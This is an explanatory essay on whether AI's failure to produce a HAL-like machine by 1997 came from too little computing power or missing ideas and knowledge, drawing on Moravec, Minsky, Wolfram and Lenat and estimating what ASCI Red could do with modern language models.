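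Moving data takes time on parallel computers too. Suppose 1,024 processors multiply two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices. Each processor computes a 512-by-512 block of the product, using 512 rows of one matrix and 512 columns of the other. It therefore receives about 17 million numbers and performs 8.6 billion operations, or 512 operations per number received. With sixteen times as many processors, each does a sixteenth of the arithmetic but still needs a quarter of the data, so the ratio falls to 128. If delivering a number takes as long as 512 operations, and processors cannot calculate while they wait, the smaller machine spends half its time waiting and the larger one spends 80 percent.

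## Whether computing power was what AI lacked

In 1997 nobody had a neural network that could hold a conversation like HAL's, however well such a network might have suited parallel hardware. Kuck wrote that "under any general definition ... artificial intelligence has so far been a failure". Boyd quotes this sentence in his radio essay, omitting some words and giving no page number. He lists only *HAL's Legacy* as a source, so the remark probably comes from Kuck's chapter, but it is hard to tell how Kuck qualified it without the surrounding passage. The opinion was common at the time. Rodney Brooks of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab said in the Los Angeles Times' *2001 Is Near, but ‘Hal’ Is Not* (1997) that "the big dream of creating a Hal failed".

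Kuck also thought that engineers could soon build HAL's hardware, which suggests that AI lacked something other than computers. He does not draw that conclusion in any surviving quotation, and his own figures partly contradict it. According to the Daily Telegraph feature *Arthur C. Clarke*, he said the brain had one to ten trillion neurons and the fastest computer had 100 billion switches, so the computer had at most a tenth of the brain's capacity. He expected later machines to close the gap, and software and parallel processing to bring further gains. He seems to have thought that both the machines and the programs still needed to improve.

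His percentage depends heavily on whether one counts neurons or synapses. The computer already had one switch for each of the 100 billion neurons in Moravec's estimate, but only a thousandth of the switches needed to match 100 trillion synapses.

Stork did draw the conclusion. He told Garfinkel that researchers did not yet have the "organization, software, structure, programming, and learning" right. Kurzweil disagreed in the same book. In the chapter that *HAL Origins* reprints, he wrote that computers would have neither the speed nor the memory for a HAL in 1997 or 2001. He called computing power necessary but not sufficient.

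### Moravec's missing factor of a million

The argument that AI lacked power was twenty years old by then. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories used:

1. The eye handles ten images per second, as in his later estimate.
2. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that carries out one simple operation, such as finding edges. If all of it works as hard as the retina, it performs 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 such operations per second, each on a whole image.
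3. A PDP-10 would need 160 seconds for one of them.
4. The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program can skip parts of a picture that do not matter. A second method, which measured how unpredictably a system changes from one state to the next, also gave a factor of about a million.

Moravec thought the shortage of computing power had distorted the whole field. Researchers knew of brute-force solutions to most of their problems but could not run them, so they spent their time looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to people trying to design a perfect airplane from first principles before anyone had an engine. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and argued that builders could then improve even a bad airplane by trial and error.

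Moravec (1977), in *INTELLIGENT MACHINES*, added that researchers had stopped talking about the problem, partly for fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding. The largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, but they cost around $10 million rather than half a million. He used chess as an example. In March 1977 a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. Chess programmers had first imitated how grandmasters recognize patterns, but they did better after switching to fast search.

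Moravec thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and that machines might match people soon afterwards. A PDP-10 executed roughly a million instructions per second, so a million of them would have matched ASCI Red, which took twenty years to arrive and did not bring a thinking machine. Moravec could reply that he had by then raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, and that in any case Sandia was using ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons. But chess had been a favorable example. Its rules define every legal move and what counts as winning, so a programmer can turn extra speed directly into better play. Nobody could write down what counts as a good reply to a worried astronaut, so a programmer could not use extra speed in the same way to improve a machine's conversation.

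### Missing ideas and missing knowledge

Stork noticed this pattern across the whole book. Computers had matched HAL in narrowly defined fields such as chess and speech, but fell far short in language understanding and common sense, where the possibilities are practically unlimited. He counted planning among the successes, although a few pages earlier he had written that current systems were not particularly good at it. The pattern doesn't explain why AI failed where it did, and others in and around the book had competing explanations.

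Wolfram thought that ordinary computers were already good enough for AI. In his Cyberfest talk *HAL Isn't Here?*, Wolfram (1997) called HAL's absence "basically just an accident". He said that early experiments had failed, people had concluded that thinking machines were impossible, and no serious scientist was still trying to build one. He compared this to the cloning of adult animals, which he thought biologists could have managed 20 or 30 years earlier but had dismissed until a few weeks before his talk. He also noted that people had worn glasses for centuries before anyone put two lenses together to make a telescope.

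He believed that AI also lacked some basic scientific ideas, and he looked for them in his own work on simple rules that produce complex behavior, though he admitted that he did not know for sure what they were. His examples show that an invention can arrive long after the technology for it, but they cannot show that AI was such a case, since many other inventions had to wait for better technology.

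Minsky also blamed missing principles, but for a different reason. He thought AI's good early progress had made researchers overconfident, so they moved on to practical problems like chess and speech recognition before they understood learning, reasoning and creativity. They ended up with what he called "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Hubbard reports that Minsky wanted better ways to represent knowledge on several levels at once. Minsky had been overconfident himself. In 1970 he told Life magazine that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. By 1997 his estimate was four to 400 years.

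Doug Lenat, who ran a company called Cycorp, thought the missing part was knowledge. He had earlier written a program that made experimental changes to itself and kept the interesting ones. It rediscovered addition and prime numbers, but after a few hours it always altered something essential and stopped. Lenat decided that a machine has to know a great deal before it can learn more. His team had spent over 13 years typing common sense into a system called Cyc, such as the fact that people who die stay dead.

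In one of his examples, "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich", the planes are flying. If "mountains" replaces "planes", Fred is flying. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs to know that mountains don't fly to understand the difference. But hand-entered knowledge had gaps. According to the Los Angeles Times, Cyc once concluded that any nonhuman living in a house is vermin, because nobody had entered any information about pets.

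In 1983 Lenat expected Cyc to be ready to learn English by itself in ten years, and in 1997 he hoped it would be ready in 2001. In *Computers versus Common Sense*, a talk he gave well after 2001, he still said that AI was held back by its lack of the millions of facts that everyone shares. Cyc never became the general intelligence he had hoped for.

### What language models changed

Language models can now talk about almost any subject and describe photographs, abilities Stork had expected to be among the last that computers would learn. Developers train such a model on a very large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network predicts the next token, and the training program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the correct token more likely. The program repeats this trillions of times.

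Lenat was right that AI lacked the knowledge writers assume their readers already have, but wrong to try to enter it by hand. That knowledge affects what people write even when nobody states it. Writers often mention planes landing and almost never mountains landing, so a network that has picked up the difference predicts text better, and training strengthens what it has picked up. Learning a fact this way takes far more computation than typing it in, but nobody has to think of the fact first.

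Speech recognizers of 1997 already used a simple form of prediction. Kurzweil's software predicted words partly from those the speaker had just said. He explained that this was hard to extend because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with their length. A vocabulary of 60,000 words allows 3.6 billion two-word sequences and 216 trillion three-word sequences. A table with one byte for each three-word sequence would have filled ASCI Red's memory 360 times, and three words are far too few to follow a conversation. A neural network needs no such table because similar words and phrases share parameters.

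Minsky had regarded speech recognition as a distraction, but research on it supplied part of what AI lacked. He was right that AI needed one general system instead of a collection of specialists, but developers built one without first working out the principles of reasoning that he considered essential. Brooks's diagnosis was less accurate. He thought AI's fatal mistake was building computer brains without bodies, and he was constructing a humanoid robot called Cog that would learn by bumping into things. Language models learned to converse without a body, and HAL's only body is its ship.

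Wolfram's claim that AI lacked ideas also looks good in hindsight. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, dates from 2017. His claim that the computers of 1997 were fast enough is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the computer has to run the model or train it.

### Running a model and training one

A rough calculation shows that training a model takes far more computing than running it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion operations per token to run, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. A large training run in 2026 might use 10^26 operations, enough to train this model on about 170 trillion tokens. The table shows how long each job would take on a machine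 like ASCI Red if it sustained a trillion operations per second, somewhat less than it reached on Linpack.

| Job | Operations | Time at 10^12 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Produce one token | 2 × 10^11 | 0.2 seconds |
| Give a 100-word answer (about 133 tokens) | 2.7 × 10^13 | 27 seconds |
| Process 1,000 tokens of earlier conversation | 2 × 10^14 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Train the model | 10^26 | 3.2 million years |

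Five tokens per second is roughly 225 words per minute, faster than most people speak. The machine could keep its intermediate results, so it would not have to reprocess the earlier conversation before every reply. But a model that reasons at length before answering might keep Bowman waiting many minutes.

Memory would be tight. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take 200 billion bytes, a third of ASCI Red's memory. Many current models are larger because they store several times as many parameters as they use for any one token. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2 trillion bytes, more than three times what ASCI Red had. Engineers could fit that model into 500 billion bytes by storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, but this would leave little space for anything else.

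The processors would also have to exchange results after every layer of the network, perhaps a hundred times per token, and would spend part of their time waiting. The real speed could easily be one token per second or less. Even so, the fastest computer of 1997 could probably have run the finished model, slowly and at great expense, but no computer of that time could have trained it, and nobody had 170 trillion tokens of text to train it on.

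This fits Stork's belief that the hardware for HAL existed, if he meant the computer aboard the ship. It also supports Moravec, because he was describing a shortage of computing power for research, and the gap for training was much larger than his factor of a million. In a year, ASCI Red could have performed about 3 × 10^19 operations, three million times too few for training.

### Computing power against better methods

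Developers have since gained both more computing power and better methods, and recent evidence suggests that the methods contributed more. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the best available. Kaplan had access to figures that outsiders have to estimate, and he said their estimates had usually been too high.

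An outside estimate supports this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so developers could reach the same performance with a sixth of the computation a year later. If such estimates assume too much computation for the newest models, as Kaplan's remark suggests, the true improvement may have been faster.

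The supply of chips has grown more slowly than methods have improved. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a developer's training runs grew at the same rate as chip sales, the sixfold yearly gain from methods and the 2.5-fold gain from chips would combine to 15-fold a year. Methods would contribute 2.6 doublings and chips 1.3, or two-thirds and one-third of the total. This split is only rough, because companies also use chips to serve customers and need not increase their training runs in step with sales.

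If methods kept improving sixfold a year, they would eventually help Wolfram's case. At that rate, they would make up ASCI Red's three-million-fold shortfall in a little over eight years, and the 1997 machine could then train a model as good as one that took 10^26 operations in 2026. The gains may well reach a limit before then. Some methods also save the most computation on very large training runs and might do little for a small one. Still, computers of the 1990s may have been fast enough for methods that nobody has yet found.

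Kaplan nevertheless called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments. They train many trial models, keep the changes that help and test those again at a larger scale, since a change that works on a small model may fail on a big one. A laboratory with more chips can try more ideas, so some of the progress later credited to algorithms results from its computing power. Better methods also make each additional chip more valuable, which gives companies a reason to buy more.

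Moravec expected this in 1976, when he wrote that more processing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment. One trial run of 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the large training run, would have taken ASCI Red more than 300 years. A researcher who thought of the right design in 1997 could not have tested it at that scale, and would have had little evidence to persuade anyone else to try it.
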